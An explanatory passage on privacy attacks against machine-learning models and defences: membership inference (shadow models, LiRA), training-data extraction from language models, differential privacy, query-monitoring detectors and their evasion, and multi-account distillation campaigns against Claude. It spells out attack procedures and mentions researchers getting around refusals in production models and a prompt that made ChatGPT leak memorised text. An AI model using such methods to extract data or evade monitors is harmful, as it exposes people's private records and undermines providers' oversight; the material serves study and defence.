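Sehatbakhsh and colleagues attribute privacy attacks to the many queries that most systems let a user make. Model inversion does need many queries, but two of the three versions of the attack by Shokri and colleagues query the target only once, with the candidate record itself. When a trusted supplier provides the inputs, outsiders cannot send altered copies of a record, compare possible values for a missing fact, or steer an input towards a class. But anyone who sees the scores from the supplier's own queries can still learn whatever they reveal about a record.

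A passive observer depends on the supplier to run the model on the record whose membership the observer wants to infer. A bank that scores new payments rarely rescores the old ones it trained on, so a shop that only observes the scores learns little about membership. The statistical agency in the housing example is more exposed if it trains the model on its own records, runs it on the same records and publishes the results, because every published prediction is then an output on a training record. Grosse and colleagues found no research on membership inference by such observers, so the best guide to what they could learn is the attacks that need only one unaltered query.

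### Seen and unseen records

Training pushes a model's answers towards the correct ones on the training records, so the model is usually more confident on those than on similar records it hasn't seen. A large difference between the two is called overfitting. The simplest attack sets one threshold and treats every record on which the model is more confident than that as a member. Shokri and colleagues developed a more elaborate attack, which learns the difference from shadow models, imitations of the target whose training data the attacker knows:

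1. Collect records like those the target learned from. The attacker can use population statistics, a noisy version of the real data, or synthetic records found by querying the target many times.
2. Train several shadow models on different parts of this collection, preferably with the same method or commercial service that produced the target.
3. Run the shadow models on records they trained on and on records they didn't, and mark each output "in" or "out".
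4. Train an attack model to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
5. Query the target with the candidate record and give its output to the attack model.

They tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. The median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. When the shadow models were trained only on synthetic records, accuracy against Google's models was still 90%. Against models trained on Texas hospital discharge records, it was over 70%.

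Later work made the attack easier. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reports that a simple threshold comes close to the accuracy of the shadow model attack. *ML-Leaks* (2018) replaces the many shadow models with one and doesn't require the attacker to know the target model's structure.

### The likelihood-ratio test

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) argues against measuring these attacks by average accuracy. It compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first gives the attacker useful information about a particular person. The paper therefore reports the true positive rate (the share of training-set members the attack identifies) at a very low false positive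 rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members).

The simple threshold fails by this measure. On an image classifier, it was 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images on which the model did best, which should be the most likely to be in the training data. Some images are so easy that the model classifies them confidently whether or not it trained on them.

The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, allows for the difficulty of each record:

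1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the candidate record and half without.
2. Take each shadow model's confidence in the correct answer and convert it to a logit. Logits roughly follow a bell curve, while confidences bunch up near 0 and 1.
3. Fit one bell curve to the logits of the models trained with the record and another to the rest.
4. Query the target with the record, convert its confidence to a logit, and compute

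   ratio = (height of the "with" curve at that logit) / (height of the "without" curve at that logit)

5. Call the record a member if the ratio is above a threshold high enough to make false positives rare.

The example scorer has only four parameters, and adding one payment to thousands barely changes them, so its scores reveal little about any single payment. Suppose the bank replaces it with a large neural network. For an unusual fraudulent payment, the shadow models' logits average 2 when trained with the payment and 0 when trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the bank's model gives a logit of 2 (a score of 0.88), the likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4. For an obvious fraud, the averages are 4.1 and 4.0. If the bank's model gives a logit of 4 (a score of 0.98), the ratio is about 1. The simple threshold would pick the obvious fraud as more likely to be in the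 training data, but only the unusual payment's score is evidence of membership.

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA and earlier attacks on the same models, using 256 shadow models. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes, and WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia text.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | True positives at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
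|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% | – |
| A threshold for each record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

At a false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still found 2.2%, 11.2% and 0.09% of the members. These differences barely show in the accuracy column.

Training the shadow models takes the most computation, although a small image model took only six minutes. An attacker can train them all in advance by leaving the candidate record out of every one, then check whether the target's confidence on that record is higher than theirs. This reduced the true positive rate by at most a fifth, and it suits an observer who can't know beforehand which records will turn up. Running shifted or mirrored copies of an image through the target improves the attack, but a trusted supplier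 would block those extra queries.

### What a positive result is worth

How far to believe a positive result also depends on how likely membership was beforehand, which statisticians call the prior. If π is the prior, the formula is

probability of membership = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose an attacker has 100,000 payments, of which the bank trained on 1,000, so the prior is 1%. An attack with 10% true positives and 0.1% false positives flags 100 of the members and 99 of the 99,000 others. A flagged payment therefore has about a 50% chance of being a member. With a prior of 50%, which most studies assume, the same attack would give 99%.

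Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, retested LiRA with lower priors and with models trained as a careful owner would train them. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10. The measures against overfitting include varying the training images and randomly switching off some neurons during training. The pretrained model had already been trained on ImageNet.

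| Training method | Accuracy on new images | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Setup of the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, with a pretrained model | 97.0% | 0.5% |

Reducing leakage did not reduce accuracy here. The original problem was also hard to detect from accuracy alone. The first model's accuracy was only about six points lower on new images than on training images, but its average loss was 71 times as high. This ratio of losses closely tracked LiRA's success, so an owner can use it as a quick check for leakage without attacking the model.

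A real attacker must also set the threshold using shadow models, because they can't see the target's scores on known members. On the models with stronger measures against overfitting, Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average. A flagged image had an average 91% chance of being a member with a prior of 10%, and 67% with a prior of 1%. These chances varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points at the lower prior. Repeating the experiment with different random choices flagged largely different images.

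These results weaken LiRA as proof that a particular person was in the data, but a 50% or 67% chance is still a strong lead for someone who can investigate further. The measures against overfitting also don't guarantee protection for an unusual record. An owner may even increase leakage by fixing another problem. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) cites evidence that adversarial training, the main defence against evasion, makes models more susceptible to membership inference.

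### When the model returns only labels

The simplest attack on a model that returns labels treats a record as a member if the model classifies it correctly. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack because its accuracy, on a test set made up equally of members and non-members, is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2

Suppose a model is right on all of its training records and 94% of new ones. An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model predicts it correctly will be right 53% of the time on an equal mix of training and new records. A correct prediction barely changes the probability of membership, raising it from a prior of 1% to 1.06%. A wrong prediction is more informative because it rules membership out.

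An attacker can do better by measuring how far the record is from the point where the label changes. For the example scorer, this distance is the weighted sum divided by the length of the weight vector, as in the evasion calculations, so an attacker who finds it by searching recovers the score that the owner withheld, up to a fixed scale. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that members lie further from the boundary than non-members in larger models too.

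Choquette-Choo and colleagues used HopSkipJump, the label-only evasion attack, to measure each record's distance from the decision boundary. On small, overfitted image models, this matched an attack that used scores. On other kinds of data, they changed the record at random and counted how often the label stayed the same. With 10,000 queries, this method's accuracy was within four percentage points of a score-based attack's. Their attacks worked almost as well against MemGuard, a defence that disguises the scores but leaves the labels unchanged.

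They tested on balanced sets and mostly reported average accuracy, the measure that Carlini and colleagues criticise. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) found that most label-only attacks failed under stricter testing, because non-members that are easy to classify can lie as far from the decision boundary as members do. *OSLO* (2024), short for "one-shot label-only", notes that these attacks typically need many queries and rarely find many members at low false positive rates. OSLO's own attack needs only one query, but the attacker must first use surrogate models to prepare the altered copy of the record that is sent.

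Hiding confidence scores helps most when the model's owner can trust whoever supplies the inputs. A passive observer who sees only labels can use only the gap attack, because the better attacks all require submitting altered records. An attacker who can query the model can still recover much of what the scores would have revealed, but needs many more queries to do so.

### Membership in a language model's training data

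LiRA is hard to run on language models because training each shadow model takes so much compute. Most studies used attacks that need less compute, and some reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

Critics dispute whether those studies measured membership at all. Outsiders rarely know what a language model trained on, so the studies used text from before the model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members. But newer text often mentions newer events, which anyone can spot without using the model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, list several papers that make this objection. One is *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* by Das, Zhang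 and Tramèr (2024), whose baselines outperformed published attacks on such tests without querying the model. When members and non-members come from the same source, the attacks that need little compute often barely beat guessing. A high score on a cutoff test is not evidence of leakage, though such tests may have been the only ones available for commercial models.

Hayes and colleagues avoided this problem by training the models themselves, so they knew which texts each had seen. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models per target. When each model made one pass through a dataset of the usual size, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

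Training repeatedly on the same data made the attack more successful. Its AUC was 0.744 against a model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 against one trained once on all of it. Against another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts used late in training were more vulnerable, as were longer ones. For many texts, however, the attack's decision was close to random and could change with the order of the training data.

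In one test, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data were in it. Half of the texts tested were in the training data, so those texts were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to rank in the top 1,000. If a text had a 1% prior probability of being in the training data, the same evidence would raise that probability to only about 2.4%.

This is probably close to the best an outsider could do against a model of that size trained in that way, since anyone without the means to train 128 shadow models has to use a weaker attack. That is less certain for the largest commercial models, because they are far bigger than any model in these tests, and larger models leaked more when Hayes and colleagues held dataset size fixed.

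### Extracting memorised text

A language model can also reveal its training data by repeating it. If the model has memorised a passage, it assigns a high probability to each successive token in it. Duddu and colleagues name duplicates in the training data and a large number of parameters as causes of memorisation.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) extracted training text from GPT-2 without needing a candidate record to test. They did need a way to recognise copied text, so they generated hundreds of thousands of passages and looked for ones on which the model was unusually confident. One test compared the model's confidence with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the passage, because a model is also confident about repetitive text it hasn't memorised. Of the 1,800 most suspicious passages, 604 were copies of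 training text, and some of these contained people's names and contact details.

Chatbots are trained further to answer questions instead of continuing text, which made them seem safer. In ChatGPT, this training hid memorised text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a kind of prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style. With about $200 worth of queries, they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they confirmed against a large collection of web text.

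In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, after first getting around refusals in two of the models. By their measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of one book almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4% before it refused to continue. Newer models had already replaced these when the study appeared. Famous books also occur many times in web data, so these results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce an email that occurs once.

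An attacker can sometimes tell that a text was in the training data without being able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues gave their model the first 50 tokens of each of the 713 texts correctly identified as training data and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even the text that was easiest to extract had only about one chance in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need some 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. A model's owner therefore can't conclude that membership is hidden just because nobody can extract the training text.

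When only trusted staff write the prompts, outsiders can't steer the model towards memorised text. But a memorised passage can still appear in what the staff publish, and a reader who recognises it can infer that it was in the training data without having access to the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits membership inference and the reconstruction of individual records no matter how clever the attacker is or how much they already know. Let M be the training algorithm, which makes some random choices, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let O be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and O,

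Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference one record can make. δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the protection fails.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain the candidate record and D′ leave it out, and let O be all the results that would lead the attacker to call the record a member. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate and the one on the right is the false positive rate, so

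true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of the members, compared with 10% in the earlier example. Among the 100,000 payments, it would flag about three members and 99 others, so the probability that a flagged payment is a member falls from 50% to about 3%.

When δ is 0, an attacker can't get around this by changing the threshold, because no result can multiply the odds of membership by more than e^ε. With a prior of 1%, the highest probability of membership any attacker can reach is as follows.

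| ε | Highest possible probability of membership |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 8 | 97% |

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on ε, and owners often choose large values. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. The formula would then allow the odds to grow by a factor of more than 300 million, which is almost no protection, although actual leakage may be much smaller. The guarantee is also weaker for people with several records. If ε is 1 for each payment and a customer made ten of the payments in the training data, the guarantee for that customer is only ε = 10.

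The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm computes how each record would change the parameters, shrinks any change above a fixed size, sums the changes and adds random noise. The size limit keeps each record's influence small enough for the noise to hide.

Differential privacy applied during training protects the model's parameters and therefore everything later computed from them. The owner can answer unlimited queries, return full scores or even publish the model without weakening the guarantee. However, training is slower and the model is less accurate, and Jebreel and colleagues argue that measures against overfitting offer a better trade-off. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, meaningfully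 reduced leakage for unusual records. The guarantee limits only what outsiders learn about single records, so it does not cover property inference.

### Private prediction

An owner who never releases the model can add the noise to its predictions instead. Dwork and Feldman (2018) formalised this approach in *Privacy-preserving Prediction*. They start with a simple method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and adds noise to the result of the models' vote. Any one training record affects only one model, and so at most one vote. Papernot describes PATE, a system built on the same idea.

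Suppose the bank trains 100 models in this way and wants ε = 0.1 for each answer. It can add random noise with a typical size of 20 votes (Laplace noise with a scale of 20) to each count and return the label with the higher total. The noise reverses the answer about 3% of the time if the models vote 90 to 10 for fraud, and about 38% of the time if they vote 55 to 45. The method therefore works well when the models agree, but poorly in close cases, where the answer depends most on individual records.

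Each answer weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, ten answers at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 1, and a hundred to ε = 10. More careful accounting makes the total grow more slowly, but a bank that scores thousands of payments an hour would soon exceed any strict limit. The limit also has to apply jointly to everyone who might share answers. Otherwise, two shops could each use a full allowance and combine what they learned.

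Private prediction adds noise only to outputs, so it doesn't protect the training data from staff who can open the underlying models or a thief who copies them. It suits an owner who keeps the models secure and uses them to answer a few important questions. Dwork and Feldman argue for it because training an accurate private model can take much more data than training an ordinary one. In practice, the advantage seems narrow. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) found experimentally that private training did better than private prediction in a wide range of settings.

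### How leakage changes with access

Differential privacy's guarantee holds even against an attacker with far more access than a consumer of predictions has. To measure how much of the permitted leakage a weaker attacker achieves, researchers can calculate the smallest ε consistent with the attack's true and false positive rates. An attack with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1% is possible only if ε is at least ln(0.1/0.001), or about 4.6. If an owner had promised ε = 1, reliable results like these would prove that the training code was faulty.

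*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) used this method to compare attackers with different access to the same kind of private training. The weakest saw only the finished model's predictions. Stronger ones saw the model at every step of training, inserted records or altered the updates, and the strongest also chose the whole dataset. The strongest attacker learned about as much as the theory allows, so nobody can prove a better guarantee without assuming a weaker attacker. Attackers with realistic access learned much less.

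That difference isn't a reliable safety margin, however. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) measured leakage without looking inside the model. For models with a guarantee of ε = 10, it found leakage equivalent to an ε of at least 6.48 on MNIST and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. The audit used the worst possible starting values for the parameters, which a customer can't choose, but the result shows that hiding the parameters doesn't by itself keep leakage low.

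On ordinary models, having the final parameters adds little to membership inference. Jebreel and colleagues cite research in which white-box attacks were only marginally better than black-box ones, because the loss on a record is the best single sign of membership and anyone with the score and the correct answer can calculate it. In the Gmail study, by contrast, having the parameters greatly raised the success rate of evasion. Keeping the parameters secret but returning detailed scores therefore makes evasion harder but does little to protect the training records. Some attacks on training data require the parameters, and Vassilev and colleagues describe research that reconstructed training records of simple neural networks from their parameters.

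Vassilev and colleagues recommend checking private training with such measurements as well as relying on the theory. The owner adds easily recognised artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and tests how well the outputs reveal them. Early audits required training many models, but newer methods use many canaries in a single training run. To estimate what a consumer could learn, the owner should test the exact outputs that consumer receives, such as rounded scores for a shop or declined payments for a buyer.

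## Deciding which users to trust

A valid login, like the loan broker's, proves that someone holds the password or key to an account, but not who they are or what they plan to do with the answers. Most of the attacks described so far consist of queries that the account allows, and some need only a few. An owner therefore has to decide how much access each user gets and when to take it away.

### What each control hinders

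Identity checks, such as asking for a company registration or a payment card, make attackers easier to punish and make it harder for them to open a second account. These checks discourage all three attacks but don't prevent them, since someone with genuine documents can still submit a payment designed to evade detection.

Contracts can forbid customers to copy the model, probe its training data or pass predictions on. They work best against a company with assets and a reputation to lose, which makes them most useful against model stealing. Terms of service won't deter a fraudster who is already committing a crime, and a customer who runs one membership test leaves almost nothing to sue over.

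A query allowance caps how many queries each account may send. If attackers can open more accounts, the cap only determines how many they need:

accounts needed = queries the attack takes / queries allowed per account, rounded up

Recovering the digit classifier with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries. With an allowance of 1,000 queries per account, an attacker would need 150 accounts. This adds $300 to the attack's cost if a fake account costs $2, and $15,000 if identity checks raise that to $100. Allowances and identity checks are therefore much more effective together than separately. An attacker who submits an evasive input prepared on a surrogate, or runs a membership test that uses one score, needs only one account under any allowance above zero.

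Even against copying, a query cap only limits the damage. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, trained a small language model on answers to maths problems, as an attacker would with answers collected from a target. The model's score on a school maths test started at 3.5% and rose by 7.5 percentage points after 1,000 answers, 10.4 after 3,000 and 15.9 after 10,000. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries instead of 10,000 would still have got nearly half the improvement.

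Delays and daily limits slow long attacks. At 100 queries a day, copying the digit classifier would take 1,500 days from one account, but 50 accounts could do it in 30. Delays also slow an evasion search that depends on feedback, but they don't protect against a membership test, because a patient's diagnosis is still sensitive when the delayed result arrives.

Revoking a user's access stops further queries, but the owner can't take back the answers already given. It works well against an attacker who is still searching for an input that evades the model, but poorly against one who has already copied the model or learned who was in the training data. Revocation also depends on noticing the attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for example, used automated safeguards and human investigators to identify 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March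 2026.

### Detecting attacks from the history of queries

A single query rarely looks suspicious, so several detectors compare each query with earlier ones. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed one for model stealing. They expected the distances between an honest customer's queries to follow roughly a bell curve. Many stealing attacks make new queries by altering old ones by a fixed amount, so the same few distances keep recurring. PRADA works separately on each customer:

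1. Store a selection of the customer's past inputs, grouped by the class the model gave them.
2. For each new input, find the closest stored input in the same class and record the distance.
3. After 100 queries, compute a standard statistic that measures how well the recorded distances fit a bell curve. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 is a perfect fit.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic falls below a threshold.

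The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA detected it. The false alarm rate is the share of benign 50-query blocks that set off at least one alarm. Juuti and colleagues devised the random-step attack themselves.

| Model and threshold | False alarms | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | Attack by Papernot and colleagues | Random-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 |
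| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

The last row leaves out one kind of honest customer, a car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Its pictures are also near copies of one another, and at that threshold they caused many false alarms. Even at the 0.6% rate, a customer who sends 6,000 queries, enough to fill 120 blocks, would have about a 51% chance (1 − 0.994¹²⁰) of causing at least one false alarm if false alarms were spread evenly. An owner who suspended accounts automatically would lose a lot of honest customers.

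*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) applied the same idea to evasion. An evader who searches with queries has to send many versions of one input, which honest users seldom do. Blacklight, a later system for image models by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, turns each image into a short fingerprint:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
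2. Write the image as one long row of numbers and take every run of 20 neighbours. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and so 3,053 runs.
3. Convert each run into a hash, a code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, using a secret value.
4. Sort the hashes numerically and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Compare the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from every account, and flag the image if more than 25 hashes match.

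Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so two versions of the same image usually have nearly identical fingerprints. Storing a million fingerprints takes about 2 gigabytes.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded, usually within seven queries, although detecting the slow Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of legitimate images. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

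Rejecting queries worked better than banning accounts. The 2019 detector kept a separate history for each account and cleared its memory after every detection, on the assumption that a ban would end the attack. In tests by Li and colleagues, it flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and attackers who carried on from new accounts succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. A false alarm also does less harm when it leads to a rejected query rather than a ban. On a service with a million queries a day, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means up to 1,000 rejected images, which is a nuisance, but wrongly banning 1,000 customers a day would be much more serious. The false alarm rate could be higher on a site where people repost popular pictures, because two copies of the same picture match no matter who sends them.

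Both detectors need a series of related queries, so they miss an evasive input or a membership test that arrives as a single query. Label-only membership tests that send thousands of altered copies of a record should be easier to catch because they resemble evasion searches, but Li and colleagues tested only evasion.

Later work weakened both. *D-ADD* (2025) judged PRADA unsuitable against attacks such as Knockoff Nets, and *ES Attack* (2020) ran PRADA on 300,000 of its own synthetic queries, none of which PRADA detected. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed that adapting to the detector could raise an attack's success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% against four such systems, including Blacklight. Stricter thresholds are only a partial answer. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against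 Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of defence has an inherent trade-off between detecting attacks and avoiding false alarms.

### When one attacker has many accounts

PRADA assumes that each attacker has one account. An attacker with four accounts can send the example scorer one payment from each, pool the answers and solve for the scorer's parameters, and no single account's history will look odd. Blacklight avoids this problem by comparing queries across all accounts, which works because an attacker searching for an evasive image submits many near-duplicates of it. Someone copying a model wants varied queries, so Blacklight may find no near-duplicates.

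Khilar studied whether a provider could detect such a group from its queries alone, when payment details and network addresses don't connect the accounts. The difficulty is that honest users also act alike. A class of students may all ask about the same homework, for example. Suppose an honest group whose queries look exactly like a copying campaign appears in a share π of weeks. A monitor that detects the campaign with probability β will also raise a false alarm over the honest group with probability β, so its overall false alarm rate is at least π·β. If the provider accepts a rate of at most α, then

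β ≤ α / π

With α = 1% and π = 5%, no monitor can catch more than 20% of such campaigns, however clever it is.

Real campaigns may be easier to tell apart from honest groups. Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to a public collection of chatbot conversations. Monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none, while those that looked for groups of accounts acting together caught campaigns built from a maths dataset in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. But the attackers made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts, far more than on a large commercial service. When their share was 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while raising few false alarms.

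A provider would also need to investigate further after an alarm. In an earlier round of tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a flagged group belonged to the attacker, but the group contained only 12% to 31% of the attacker's accounts, so banning them would leave most of the campaign running. If other evidence had already identified 30% of the attacker's accounts, the method could find nearly all the rest, although that test assumed the provider knew the size of the campaign. This preprint by one independent researcher used consumer chats, with internet addresses standing in for accounts, so the percentages may not apply to a commercial service, though the bound on β doesn't depend on that data.

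### Distillation campaigns against commercial models

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their own models on Claude's answers. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies used proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

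Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic now attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and trained on the responses. Khilar gives the report's figures for one such relay. The campaigns differed in the number of exchanges per account.

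| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 3,500 | About 43,000, or 470 a day |
| One relay of customers' requests, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56, or 6 a day |

A limit of 100 exchanges per account per day would have held the accounts attributed to Alibaba to a total of 350,000 a day, about a fifth of their average. It probably wouldn't have affected the relay. Relays are also the hardest case for query monitoring, because their queries come from real users.

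Other developers have made similar claims. Khilar cites a Google report of a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of large-scale distillation. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says both firms told a US House of Representatives committee about such activity on their platforms.

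Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its February attributions. Its evidence included internet addresses, infrastructure and details attached to the requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts, some of which shared payment methods, to specific researchers, and matched the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. The Alibaba accounts, according to Khilar, were identifiable because they all used one fixed prompt. A monitor that sees only queries wouldn't have much of this evidence, because it comes from information about the accounts.

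Outsiders can't check most of the accusation, because the logs belong to Anthropic. The company also competes with those it accuses, and in its February statement it used the campaigns to argue for controls on chip exports. These are reasons to want independent evidence, though they don't make the accusation false. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Internazionale reported, and Anthropic's February statement contains no response from the other three companies. The counts also don't show how much the accused companies' models improved. Anthropic objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms, not to distillation itself.

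The best outside support for the developers' claims comes from the US government. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of industrial-scale distillation in a White House memo. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that, according to MeriTalk, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The advisory shows that the agencies believe the accusation, but they may have relied partly on the developers' own logs. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.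 Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so this evidence isn't fully independent either. It seems likely that large-scale copying took place, but the exact numbers and each company's share remain the developers' claims.

In response, Anthropic added new detectors for coordinated accounts, shared technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and tightened its checks on educational, security research and startup accounts, which it said attackers exploited most often.

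### Stolen accounts and insiders

Anthropic describes the accounts in its reports as fraudulent, which suggests that attackers opened them under false pretences. A thief who takes over an honest customer's account doesn't need to pass an identity check and also gets the customer's allowance and good record. Suppose a shop sends the bank 500 payments an hour and someone steals its access key. The thief needs four extra queries to copy the example scorer, and any allowance large enough for the shop would let them through unnoticed. Larger attacks are easier to notice because they change the account's usual pattern.

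The bank can make a stolen key less useful by accepting it only from the shop's servers, replacing it regularly and letting the shop see its usage. The bank also needs a way to cancel one key without cutting off the shop. These measures don't stop a shop employee who uses the proper key on the proper server. To prevent misuse by employees, the bank depends on its contract with the shop and on the shop's supervision.

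Insiders at the bank can do more damage. A member of staff who can open the model file already has the parameters, so limiting and monitoring queries doesn't help. Having the parameters also makes evasion much more reliable, as in the Gmail study. Staff who can read the training records don't need to infer them. The bank can instead give few people access to the parameters, log each copy and keep those people away from the training data. Differentially private training still limits what someone with only the parameters can learn about individual records.

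### Graded access and its costs

An owner can use graded access, which gives verified users more queries, more detailed outputs or more capable models than the public. The bank could give anonymous users only a label, verified shops a rounded score, and its own analysts the full score with an explanation.

Limiting the detail in a model's outputs protects against some attacks that limiting the number of queries can't prevent. A user who may send only one record and receives only a label can use only the gap attack, which usually reveals little about membership. But a small model is still easy to steal using labels alone, and graded access doesn't stop an evasive input that the attacker prepared elsewhere.

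Anthropic's experience with research and startup accounts suggests that higher tiers attract impostors. The tiers also work only if verified users don't share what they receive. If one shop resells its scores, everyone who buys them gets the higher level of access without passing a check.

Monitoring also harms honest users, and researchers are especially exposed because testing a model resembles copying it. In one of Khilar's experiments, harmless runs of a standard maths test from 3 or 10 accounts set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did. Automatic bans would therefore block the people who check a provider's claims about its model. Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts on it.

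Stricter checks are also harder on small customers. A large company can supply registration papers and negotiate a higher allowance, while a two-person startup may have no trading history and a student may have no institutional email address. People in a country the provider doesn't serve can't qualify, no matter what they prove. Some of them probably use the proxy services that Anthropic describes, and lose access when Anthropic shuts down those services' accounts.

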